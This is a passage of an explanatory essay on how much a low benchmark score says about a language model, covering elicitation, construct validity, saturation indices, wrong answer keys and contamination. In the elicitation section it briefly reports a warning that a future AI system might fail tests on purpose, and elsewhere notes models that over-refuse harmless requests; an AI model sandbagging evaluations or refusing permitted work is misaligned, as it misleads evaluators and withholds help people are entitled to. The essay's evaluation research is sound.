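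Whether to discount a low score that reflects a lack of practice depends on what the score is for. Someone who plans to train the model further should discount it if practice would fix it, because they care about what the model could do afterwards. Someone who will use the model as it is has no such reason, since a model that can't do school mathematics today is bad at it, whatever the reason. The discount is safest when the model lacks practice at something the user will never need, such as answering by picking one of four letters.

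### When the test is merely easy

A test can be easy without anyone gaming it, and the case for discounting is then different. In Esposito and Zhang's model, an item's power to tell leading models apart is

d = φ(θ − c)(1 − z),

where θ is now the item's difficulty, c is the ability of the leading models, and z runs from 0 to 1 with the item's exposure to leaks and tuning. The function φ is highest when difficulty matches ability and falls away on both sides. An item that is far too easy has a d near zero, and so does one that has leaked completely.

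A slightly low score on an easy test can be discounted, but a very low one is a strong warning, which is why easy tests can still serve as filters. Suppose a strong model fails 2% of the items on an easy test through its own mistakes, and a slightly weaker one fails 4%. A failure on any one item is then twice as likely from the weaker model. But if 3% of the items are faulty and every model fails those, the failure rates become 4.9% and 6.9%. A failure is now only 1.4 times as likely from the weaker model, and faulty items cause most of the strong model's failures. Real mistakes are so rare on an easy test that faulty items and accidents account for a large share of the failures. That is a good reason to discount a score of 93% where rivals have 96%, but it doesn't explain a score of 50%.

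### Failure proves less than success

A second argument for discounting a low score, which applies even to tests that nobody has gamed, is that a model may fail at a task because the tester did not manage to draw out an ability it has. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, conclude that tests can set a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound. More training, better tools or a different prompt may turn failure into success, and there is no principled way to tell when a tester has got the most out of a model.

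Their point can be put as a likelihood ratio. Let e be the probability that a tester's effort draws out an ability the model has. A model without the ability always fails, and a model with it fails with probability 1 − e, so failure favours "lacks the ability" by a ratio of

1 / (1 − e).

A careless test with e = 0.3 gives a ratio of 1.4, while a thorough one with e = 0.9 gives 10. If three teams try separate approaches, each with e = 0.5, and all of them fail, the ratio is 2³ = 8, provided that the approaches don't share a flaw. Repeated failure under strong elicitation, meaning a serious effort to get the model to show what it can do, is therefore good evidence that the model lacks the ability.

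Barnett and Thiergart allow that testers' failure to elicit a dangerous ability, such as finding security holes, could in principle count as evidence if the testers are better than any attacker at getting results from the model. Testers might have that advantage if, for instance, they can retrain the model and attackers can't. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that current tests meet this condition, and they warn that a future system might fail on purpose.

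The asymmetry is less useful to someone choosing a model for ordinary work. Safety testers worry about hidden abilities because those abilities could be dangerous, but a buyer gains nothing from an ability that nobody can draw out. If the people who ran the benchmark tried harder than the buyer will, the buyer will probably fail too. Discounting a low score is justified when the buyer could easily get better results than the testers did. Transformer's *When high scores don’t mean high intelligence* gives the example of a model that is bad at producing JSON, a data format common in benchmarks, and so may appear incapable of many tasks it could do in plain text. The article suggests measuring the formatting skill separately to show how much of the failure it explains.

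Success on a benchmark shows an ability only if the model needed that ability to succeed, and a model that has memorized the answers doesn't need it. Both a pass and a failure are therefore poor evidence of ability on a badly contaminated benchmark.

### If everyone prepares

The strongest objection to discounting a low score is that every developer prepares for benchmarks. Lambert, who teaches a course on the later stages of training, tells students that every training decision in the course is decided by benchmark scores, from the mix of data to which version to release. If every developer works this way, preparation doesn't explain why one model scores lower than another. A low score also looks worse on a test the developers were aiming at than on a surprise test, because the model was tested under favourable conditions.

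The reply is right if the premise is, but it is sensitive to exceptions. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that every weak model's developer prepares and the model still scores low half the time. A strong model scores low 5% of the time if its developer prepared and 60% of the time if not. What a low score is worth then depends on how many developers of strong models bother:

| Strong models whose developers prepared | Chance that a strong model scores low | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a low scorer is weak, from even odds |
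|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 10 | 91% |
| 80% | 16% | 3.1 | 76% |
| 50% | 32.5% | 1.5 | 61% |
| 20% | 49% | 1.0 | 51% |

If one developer in five doesn't optimize for a benchmark, the objection is much weaker, and some developers do put less effort into certain benchmarks. Anthropic wrote that it had "optimized somewhat less for math and computer science competition problems" with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in favour of business tasks. Zuckerberg said that Anthropic generally concentrated on coding and agents, OpenAI on reasoning, and Meta on quick answers for consumers.

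The objection is strongest for old benchmarks of basic skills, because practice has diminishing returns. In the experiment by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, extra practice often raised the scores of older models that had been guessing by more than 10 points. It helped newer models comparatively little, probably because they had already had most of the benefit. Once nearly every model has seen huge numbers of school mathematics problems, one developer's extra effort hardly changes the ranking, and there is no good reason to discount a current model's very low score on GSM8K.

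A low score is weaker evidence on Chatbot Arena, where ratings have no ceiling and a developer can keep gaining on its rivals by tuning to voters' tastes. Even if all developers prepare equally for a test, it may reward the wrong thing, and a model that fails it may lack only a shortcut. In *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, shash42 argues that developers eventually find the simplest way to raise a score, and that this has repeatedly turned out not to be the ability people thought the benchmark measured.

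A developer that tried to score well on a benchmark and failed would also say it hadn't been trying. The claim is more credible if the developer made it before anyone saw the score. The model should also show strong results in the areas the developer worked on instead, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in coding.

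## The case that a single score says little about quality either way

The evidence for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's skill at coding was a score on another benchmark. People who treat a low score as a warning and people who discount it both rely on some test they trust. A third view is that nobody should judge a model's quality from any score, high or low, until someone has shown that the test measures that quality.

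Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its users say it measures. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as intelligence, which nobody can observe directly. In Transformer, four researchers from the Oxford Internet Institute give the example of LinkedIn, which tells fast players of its puzzle games that they are "smarter than 95% of CEOs". Speed at sudoku is a poor measure of intelligence, even if the site times its players perfectly.

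### One score, three conclusions

When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it listed a GPQA score of 87% as evidence of graduate-level reasoning. In a talk soon afterwards, *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, Reuel considered three very different claims that someone might base on that score: that the model is good at graduate-level reasoning, that it can write the listener's research paper, and that it can help with high school homework. Reuel doubted even the first, because GPQA has only multiple-choice questions, covers only three sciences and doesn't necessarily require reasoning.

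The same applies to low scores. GPT-4's 39% on GPQA Diamond was good evidence that it was bad at very hard science questions. That was a reason to be cautious about using it for a chemistry research paper, but it meant almost nothing for high school homework, which is far easier.

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) sets out the evidence such conclusions need. A test's questions should cover the skill it is meant to measure. GPQA's expert-written questions do this fairly well for biology, physics and chemistry, but not for science in general. Scores should also agree with other tests of the same skill, and agree less with tests of different skills. They should also predict something outside the test, such as results on a PhD qualifying exam. The paper that introduced GPQA compared models with human experts but did not provide the last two kinds of evidence.

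A test can therefore be valid for one conclusion and not for another. Salaudeen and colleagues quote the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl, who wrote in 1955, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

### What the makers of 445 benchmarks reported

Most benchmark papers provide little of this evidence. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search and then GPT-4o mini narrowed 46,114 articles to 522, and 29 experts read those, kept 445 and answered 21 questions about each.

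For 46 of the papers, a second expert repeated the work. Agreement between the experts, measured by a statistic that allows for guessing, averaged 0.524. With k possible answers and a share p of matching ones, the statistic is

κ = (p − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k),

so on a yes-or-no question 0.524 would mean that the experts agreed 76% of the time. The review's percentages are therefore less exact than their decimal places suggest.

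Of the 445 articles, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so only about 41% of the articles (0.782 × 0.522) had a widely accepted definition. Just over half (53.4%) gave any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

These figures describe what researchers reported, and a test can be valid even if its makers never checked. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. Bean and colleagues still judge GSM8K generally valid as a test of school mathematics, and object mainly when people use its results as evidence of logical reasoning.

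### Tests that measure something else

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, checked whether related tests agree. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and dropped eight because of saturation or formatting problems. Reasoning benchmarks often correlated as strongly with knowledge benchmarks as with each other. If reasoning and knowledge are separate qualities, reasoning benchmarks should correlate more strongly with each other. A low score on a "reasoning" benchmark is therefore poor evidence of a weakness in reasoning specifically.

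Using the same format (multiple choice, exact matching of a written answer, or marking by another language model) predicted similar rankings between benchmarks about twice as strongly as testing the same concept did, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138 in a statistical model that included both factors.

Some low scores had little to do with the quality the benchmark is meant to measure. In one item from BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A prejudiced model might choose John, but so might one that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks.

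A model that scores low on one benchmark may be strong in a related area. In DecodingTrust-Fair, a model predicts from a person's race, gender, age and education whether they earn more than $50,000, and it loses points if its predictions differ between groups. Models that did well on knowledge benchmarks tended to do worse on this one, possibly because they knew more about real inequality. Similarly, models that scored high on tests of refusing harmful requests tended to refuse more harmless ones too, so they often scored low on tests of answering harmless requests.

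### Passing the tests and getting merged

The most useful evidence about a benchmark shows whether its scores predict performance in real work. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined this for SWE-bench Verified. In a real project, passing tests is not enough, because the software's maintainers also read a proposed change and decide whether to merge it.

METR hired four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects, covering 95 of its 500 issues. They reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models without being told who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes approved would score 50%.

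On this adjusted scale, merge rates were on average 24 percentage points below the test scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Even allowing for their inconsistency, maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some of these changes had bad style, while others broke code elsewhere or did not fix the problem.

The ranking seems to have changed too. METR estimated how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate falls to 50%:

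| Model | Judged by the tests | Judged by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |

GPT-5 drops from second place to a tie for last, and METR found its code quality substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic models. The Spearman correlation between the two columns is about 0.46. This is only weak evidence that a lower-scoring model can be the better choice, because the comparison covers five models and METR calls its estimates unstable.

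The study is less helpful to the claim that low scores mean little. METR also had maintainers look at 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a wrongly rejected change on only one issue. Let s be the share of issues on which a model passes the tests, q the share of passing changes that maintainers would accept, and f the share of failing changes that they would accept. The share they would accept overall is

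m = qs + f(1 − s).

A low score limits how good a model can be at this work, even though a high score guarantees little. Because q can't exceed 1, m is at most s + f(1 − s). If f is 1/27, a model that scores 30% could get at most 33% of its changes accepted. A model that scores 70% could get up to 71% accepted, but only 36% if q is one half.

The 1/27 figure comes from a small sample that METR did not choose at random. If f were 19%, about the highest value consistent with that result, the limit for the 30% model would be 43%. The limit also applies only to models run as METR ran them, with one attempt and no feedback, and METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the rejected changes. The newest model it studied was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

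The coding company Cognition has since made a benchmark, FrontierCode, that tries to measure directly whether maintainers would merge a model's code. According to Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, more than 20 maintainers helped write the marking criteria, spending over 40 hours on each task. In June 2026, the highest score on the hardest part was 13.4%, by Claude Opus 4.8.

Common-sense benchmarks have had mixed success at predicting performance on related tasks. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) tested 23 open models on four such benchmarks and on eight other tasks that should need the same kind of knowledge. After allowing for model size and scores on unrelated tests, the benchmarks clearly improved predictions for only a few tasks, mainly one about characters' false beliefs and one about physical events in stories. Removing faulty items or rewording the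 questions did not improve the predictions. Some of the tasks had very few items, one only 31, so the study could easily have missed a real relationship.

### Ten points can be a small step or a large one

Even a valid test may not show how much worse a low-scoring model is. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics exam is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets 4, but it would be absurd to call them 50% better. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on measuring AI progress, uses this example to argue that benchmark scores can rank models but can't measure how much better one is than another.

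The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, gets distances by assuming a particular curve between capability and score:

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates models. Solving for C gives

C = D + (1/α) ln(s / (1 − s)).

Moving from 50% to 60% therefore takes 0.41/α units of capability, and moving from 89% to 99% takes 2.50/α, about six times as much. With a curve based on the normal distribution instead, the second step is 4.3 times the first. According to the essay, other curves can fit benchmark data just as well, so the data alone don't determine which ratio is right.

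How much a point matters also depends on the task. An autopilot that gives the correct control inputs 90% of the time is useless, while a model that makes a scientific breakthrough in 10% of its attempts would be extraordinary. The scale problem also affects the case for discounting a low score, because splitting a 20-point deficit into 10 points of ability and 10 of preparation assumes that every point represents the same amount of ability.

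### Prediction without a definition

The best reply is that a test can be useful even if nobody agrees on what it measures. Salaudeen and colleagues, following the psychometricians Lissitz and Samuelsen, give the example of problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. If scores on these problems reliably predict accuracy on university linear algebra, the scores are a valid guide for someone who needs help with linear algebra, whether the underlying ability is "mathematical reasoning" or "pattern recognition".

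Zhu found no good evidence that the four benchmarks of paid work and tool use measured a distinct "economic" ability. The average of the other benchmarks predicted scores on these four well, and the four did not form a factor of their own. Zhu concludes that anyone who calls a benchmark valid should specify which test of validity it passed. However, the average predicted scores on the same leaderboard, not performance in an actual job, so METR's comparison with maintainers is more informative despite its small size.

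Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that a flawed mathematics benchmark would be a serious problem if it were the only one, but there are many, and their separate errors should partly cancel out. Errors cancel out less when benchmarks share them, and the effect of marking format that Desai and colleagues found suggests that some errors are shared. Kearns also warns that the main factor behind a set of scores may largely reflect model size.

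### Where the three views differ

All three views allow that a low score can be misleading. People who treat it as a warning expect anyone who dismisses the score to explain why, while sceptics about validity expect anyone who cites it to justify doing so. The sceptics can accept that benchmarks correlate with one another and still ask whether any of them predicts how well a model does the work a user cares about.

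People who hold this view agree with those who discount low scores that a low score on a gamed benchmark is weak evidence. But they would not automatically trust a hard held-out test instead, since a test can be secret, difficult and free of errors and still measure the wrong thing. They are just as suspicious of high scores used to defend a low-scoring model.

The sceptics are right to doubt broad claims such as "this model reasons badly", but doubts about validity don't make a score worthless. In the earlier example of a held-out test, the probability of a low score was 0.8 for a weak model and 0.1 for a strong one, a likelihood ratio of 8. If there is a 50% chance that the test is irrelevant, and both kinds of model would score low on an irrelevant test 45% of the time, the probabilities become 0.625 and 0.275 and the ratio falls to 2.3. A low score would still raise the probability that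 the model is weak from 50% to 69%. The chance of irrelevance would have to be about 90% for the ratio to fall to 1.2.

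## Whether a saturated benchmark still separates models

Even a test that measures the right thing can stop distinguishing between good models. In Vals AI's last table for GPQA Diamond, from September 2026, the top five models score between 93.94% and 95.45%, a difference of three questions out of 198. Further down, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 75.25% with its reasoning mode on, a late-2024 version of GPT-4o scores 53.79%, and GPT 3.5 scores 30.56%. The benchmark still separates the leaders from older models, though it can no longer rank the leaders themselves.

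### Sixty benchmarks

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured how common saturation is. They found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept text-only benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports and had clear scoring rules and a reasonably current leaderboard. They then added a few from highly cited papers and some to fill gaps, such as tests in several languages. The final 60 include GPQA, GSM8K, MMLU and SWE-bench.

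The study distinguishes saturation from stagnation, in which the top models score about the same but still far below the highest score achievable in practice. In slides about the study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the first version of the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI as an example of stagnation. Models had similar scores on it until a new kind of model pulled ahead. A model slightly behind the leaders has almost nothing left to gain on a saturated benchmark, but it can still improve a lot on a stagnated one, where even the leaders fail many items.

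Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 were highly or very highly saturated. The share was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old. That trend is not statistically significant, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, treats it as only suggestive. Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age, but the crowdsourced ones were older on average, so the effects of authorship and age are hard to separate.

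Private benchmarks, which keep their test data secret, were about as saturated as public ones. Akhtar and colleagues conclude that secrecy alone does not prevent saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks they studied were private. If private benchmarks saturated at the overall rate of 48%, there would be a 7% chance that none of the four was saturated. Even that result would have missed the usual 5% standard for significance, so the study provides very little evidence about whether secrecy helps.

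Saturation also changes which scores developers publish. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no score on MMLU or on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Indian models do best on these two benchmarks, so a high rank among the published scores may mean only that the strongest models are missing.

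### The saturation index

The figure of 29 comes from an index that compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, s₁ and s₅, with the noise in that gap. The first step is the standard error of the difference:

SE = √( (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / n^α ),

where n is the number of items and α is 0.5. The gap divided by this standard error is R, and the index is

S = exp(−R²).

An index near 1 means the gap is tiny compared with the noise. Akhtar and colleagues label saturation "very high" at 0.9 and above, "high" from 0.7 to 0.9, "moderate" from 0.3 to 0.7, "low" from 0.01 to 0.3, and "very low" below 0.01.

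The formula sets α to 0.5, which is an odd choice. The ordinary standard error divides by n, which corresponds to α = 1. With α = 0.5, the formula divides by the square root of n, so GPQA Diamond's 198 items count as only 14, and MMLU's 14,079 count as 119. Akhtar and colleagues chose this value because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and they didn't want size to dominate the results.

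If the best score on a 198-item benchmark is 94% and the fifth-best is 91%, the numerator is 0.0564 + 0.0819 = 0.1383. Dividing by 14.07, the square root of 198, and taking the square root of the result gives a standard error of 0.099, so R is 0.03 / 0.099 = 0.30 and S is about 0.91, which is "very high". Dividing by 198 instead gives a standard error of 0.026 for the same scores, so R is 1.14 and S is about 0.28, which is "low".

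Akhtar and colleagues report that their own results are similarly sensitive. When they switched to the real n, the order of the 60 benchmarks from most to least saturated stayed much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 11 benchmarks (18.3%) kept their label. Even comparing the top three models instead of the top five changed about half the labels. The order is therefore fairly trustworthy, unlike the headline count of 29. Other researchers have already used the index with the same settings. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), for example, applies it to seven writing benchmarks.

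The labels don't suit the real n either. In the example, a gap of 1.14 standard errors earns the label "low saturation", although a conventional test needs 1.96 standard errors to tell two models apart. With the real n, that threshold corresponds to an index of exp(−1.96²), or about 0.02. Recalculating the five cases that Akhtar and colleagues work through gives a clearer picture:

| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth | Published index | Index with the real n | Gap in standard errors, real n |
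|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.6 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 | 0.14 | 1.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | below 0.001 | 2.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 | below 0.001 | 4.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | below 0.001 | 8.7 |

By the conventional standard, LiveBench and MATH-500 can't separate the best model from the fifth-best, but LiveCodeBench can, even though its published label is "high saturation".

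One reason to use a larger standard error is that leaderboards often mix scores from different harnesses, which adds noise that the ordinary formula leaves out. But differences between harnesses don't depend on the number of items, so a fixed allowance for them would make more sense. The choice of α also affects one of the study's main findings, that larger benchmarks are less saturated. The index falls as n rises even if the scores stay the same, so part of that finding results from the formula itself.

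A high index doesn't show that models have mastered a task, either. The formula uses the best observed score in place of a separate measure of the ceiling. LiveBench gets 0.99 although its top models score only about 79%, which Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge looks more like stagnation. Scores of 51% and 48% on 198 items would get 0.97, higher than the 0.91 for scores of 94% and 91%, because the formula's noise estimate is largest in the middle of the scale.

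If the index S is calculated with the real n and the noise is normally distributed, the likelihood ratio in favour of the lower model being worse, rather than equally good, can't exceed exp(R²/2), which is 1/√S. An index of 0.28 limits the ratio to 1.9. For the top five models on GPQA Diamond in September 2026, the index is 0.64 and the limit is 1.25, so being fifth could raise the probability that a model is worse than the leader from 50% to at most 56%.

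Other definitions can give different results from this one. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) counts a benchmark as saturated when more than half the models score above 80%. GPQA Diamond just qualifies, since 70 of the 138 models in Vals AI's table score above 80%. Yet the lowest of those 70 is 15 points behind the leader, or almost five standard errors, so the benchmark clearly separates those two.

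### When the answer key is wrong

The practical ceiling of a benchmark is often below 100% because some of its answers are wrong. Let ρ be the share of items with a wrong key, a the model's accuracy on the sound items, and g the share of faulty items on which it happens to give the same wrong answer as the key. Its score is

s = (1 − ρ)a + ρg.

Suppose 6% of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong. A model that correctly answers 99% of the items with valid keys and matches 5% of the wrong keys scores 93.4%. A weaker model that correctly answers 97% of the items with valid keys but matches 60% of the wrong keys scores 94.8%. Near the ceiling, a weaker model can therefore outscore a stronger one by matching more of the wrong keys.

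Some models may already be matching wrong answers in GPQA Diamond's answer key. labindex, a site that summarises benchmarks, cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 8% of the questions may be invalid, which would be 16 of the 198. If all 16 had wrong keys, a model that always gave the true answer would score 91.9%. Seventeen models in Vals AI's table score higher. Those models must be matching some of the wrong answers, unless the estimate is too high or some of the 16 questions are merely ambiguous.

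Researchers have long known about such errors in older benchmarks. Land and Bikel (2026) recount in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* that an audit of MMLU found enough errors to change the ranking of models and led to a corrected edition, MMLU-Redux. In 2025, Vendrow and colleagues produced revised "platinum" versions of GSM8K and MMLU's high school mathematics questions. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a recurring mistake in which the answer key treats percentage growth as linear. A model that correctly answers that $100 growing at 10% a year becomes $121 after two years gets no credit, because the key lists $120.

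Some mistakes near the ceiling are not caused by errors in the answer key. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly fails one GSM8K question. It is an accidental trick question that people also get wrong, and the author doubts that such mistakes matter much in practice.

Land and Bikel looked for wrong keys with item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' ability and the difficulty of items together. They analysed 20,986 items from seven benchmarks, using the answers of 114 models. The probability that a model with ability θ matches the key on an item is

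P = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where b is the item's difficulty, a (not the accuracy in the earlier formula) is how sharply the item separates models, c is the chance of matching the key by guessing, and d is the probability that an extremely strong model matches it. On a sound item, stronger models match the key more often and d is close to 1. On an item with a wrong key, stronger models often match it less. Land and Bikel fitted each item twice, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0, and flagged the items for which 0 fitted better.

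GPT-5.4, combining the opinions of several strong models, judged that 95% of the 200 most suspicious items had wrong answer keys. Mistakes shared by the models could have affected this result. Land and Bikel also found that later benchmarks had copied errors from GSM8K and from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. A model may therefore lose points on two benchmarks because of the same wrong answer key.

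Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B is a reward model, a model that judges other models' answers, and it scores well on a leaderboard for such models. It agreed with the wrong keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. Land and Bikel suspect contamination or excessive tuning to the benchmark, though they can't tell which. Competing models' lower scores would partly reflect correct judgments that were counted as errors because the key was wrong.

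Newer, harder benchmarks have many errors too. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) could confirm only 668 of the 2,500 expert-level questions in Humanity's Last Exam as originally written. They corrected 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the revised version, and 30 to 40 points higher on items where the question or answer had been wrong. Models helped to propose and check the corrections, which may have biased the new answers towards what models tend to say. Even so, errors in the original benchmark explain part of the low scores on it.

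FrontierMath's problems can take a specialist hours or days to solve. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports errors in 42% of them, even though experts wrote the problems and they were kept secret. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12. According to the news digest backlist, scores rose but the ranking stayed broadly similar.

*From Small to Large* (2026) found much the same in an audit of medical questions. Claude Opus 5.5 checked 612 questions without seeing the tested models' answers, and a second reviewer tried to defend every answer key it challenged. Removing the 125 questions that both rejected raised all twelve models' scores by two or three points. Two DeepSeek models that had tied at 86.83% moved 0.3 points apart, but the order was otherwise unchanged. The audit relied on AI judgement, but it suggests that wrong keys usually affect the order only when models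 have nearly equal scores.

### Small gaps and large ones

A small gap near the ceiling is almost no evidence of which model is better, even when the models are compared question by question. Suppose the leader on GPQA Diamond gets everything right that the fifth-place model does, plus three more questions. If two equally good models differed on three questions, one of them would get all three right 2 × (1/2)³ = 25% of the time. The probability falls to 6% with five questions and 3% with six. In a single run, a gap of fewer than six questions, or about 3 points, can therefore never be significant at the 5% level on this benchmark.

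Claude Opus 4.5 scores 85.86% with reasoning on, 9.6 points behind the leader, a gap of more than three standard errors. Wrong answer keys can't create a gap larger than their share of the benchmark. If 8% of the keys were wrong, they could account for at most 8 points, and only if the leader matched every wrong key and Opus 4.5 matched none. Most of the gap probably reflects a difference in ability or preparation.

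A very large gap may come from the model or from the test. GPT 3.5's age is enough to explain why it is 65 points behind the leader. Mistral Medium 3.5's score of 34.85% is harder to explain. It is about half of Mistral Large 3's 68.43%, although Medium 3.5 used six times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Laguna M.1 is last with 27.02%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, while Laguna XS.2, presumably a smaller model, scores 55.05%. Mistral Medium 3.5 and Laguna M.1 may be bad at graduate science, but they may also have reached the output limit before answering or left out the phrase that the grader looks for. Reading a few dozen of their failed answers would probably show which.

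## How far contamination raises competitors' scores

A model can also rank low because its rivals saw the test questions during training. Suppose a clean model, whose training data contained none of the test's items, has a rival of equal ability. Both would get a share a of the items right without help. If a share k of the items leaked into the rival's training data, and the leak lets it answer a share m of the leaked items it would have missed, the clean model falls behind by

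k · m · (1 − a).

A leak can raise a model's score only on questions the model would otherwise miss, which limits its effect on a high score. If the leader on GPQA Diamond owed its whole 9.6-point lead over Claude Opus 4.5 to a leak, it would have had to learn the answers to about two thirds of those questions. On a test where both models' true accuracy was 40%, learning the same fraction would raise the leader's score by about 41 points.

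### How test items get into training data

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) lists four ways benchmark questions get into training data. Web crawlers pick up the files in which researchers publish a benchmark. They also pick up blog posts, teaching materials and worked solutions that repeat the questions. Collections of practice questions for the later stages of training may include benchmark questions, and some developers add them on purpose. The fixes for SWE-bench problems are in public code repositories, so a model can memorise them from ordinary training on code.

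Reddy M and Karmakar searched the web for 513 MMLU questions. For 13.8% of them, the results contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. By the formula above, a model with a true accuracy of 70% could gain at most 0.138 × 0.30, or 4.1 points, from those questions. They estimate an average gain of 4.0 points, but they calculated this by multiplying accuracy by the contamination rate and by 0.4 rather than measuring it. Since 4.0 points is almost the maximum, the real gain from these pages is probably smaller. Reworded copies, which the search would miss, could add to it.

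### Why the same leak helps some models more

*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes an experiment that added copies of the MATH test set to pretraining data, the large body of text a model first learns from. Scores rose with the number of copies and with model size. Tests on altered versions of the problems indicated that the models had memorised answers rather than become better at mathematics. Adding more fresh text weakened the effect.

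The effect of contamination can also fade with further training. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) compares clean and contaminated versions of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The contaminated version's lead on GSM8K jumped when it was trained on the test items, then closed as training continued. Later fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, could bring the lead back. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), the effect of 144 repetitions was still statistically significant after much more training, but the effect of intermediate numbers of repetitions was not. A few copies of a test item early in pretraining may therefore no longer raise the score by the time a developer releases the model.

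A leak near the end of training can raise scores much more. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 53.3% after training on three full copies of six benchmarks, mixed with 10,000 clean examples. A version trained on 15,000 clean examples instead averaged 42.5%. The gain was 18 points on the 2025 AIME, zero on another school mathematics contest, and about 17 points on GPQA Diamond, going by the averages. A third version, trained on 1.2 million clean examples, averaged 61.2%, so a large amount of extra ordinary training raised the average more than training directly on the tests did.

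The effect of contamination also depends on how hard the leaked items are. Esposito and Zhang argue that hard items are less likely than easy ones to leak word for word, because specialists write them under controlled conditions and they circulate less. Strong models would answer most easy items correctly anyway, so leaked easy items mainly help weaker models.

### A newly written twin of GSM8K

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) built GSM1k, a new version of GSM8K, to see how far models' scores would fall. Recht and colleagues had done much the same for ImageNet. Zhang, Da and colleagues paid people to write new problems without help from language models, and kept 1,205 that matched GSM8K in the number of steps and the size of the answers.

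The new problems seem to have matched the old ones well. When people saw four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 22% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones, so the new test was, if anything, slightly easier.

The models with the largest drops scored about 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. With tests of this size, a model that scores around 80% could show a gap of about 3 points by chance, so the largest drops were real, but many of the small ones may have been due to chance. Phi and Mistral models of almost every size did worse on GSM1k. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's text tended to drop further, with a correlation of about 0.6, which suggests that some had partly memorised it.

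The leading models of the time, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. Their developers may have been more careful with training data, or the models may have been so good at arithmetic that leaked questions barely raised their scores. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for just one model.

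A model's score could drop a lot even if the model was good at mathematics. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as Llama2-70B, a model over 25 times its size. In 2024, an uncontaminated small model could therefore have scored 6 to 8 points below an equally able but contaminated rival on GSM8K, while an uncontaminated leading model would have been at almost no disadvantage.

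### The same questions in other words

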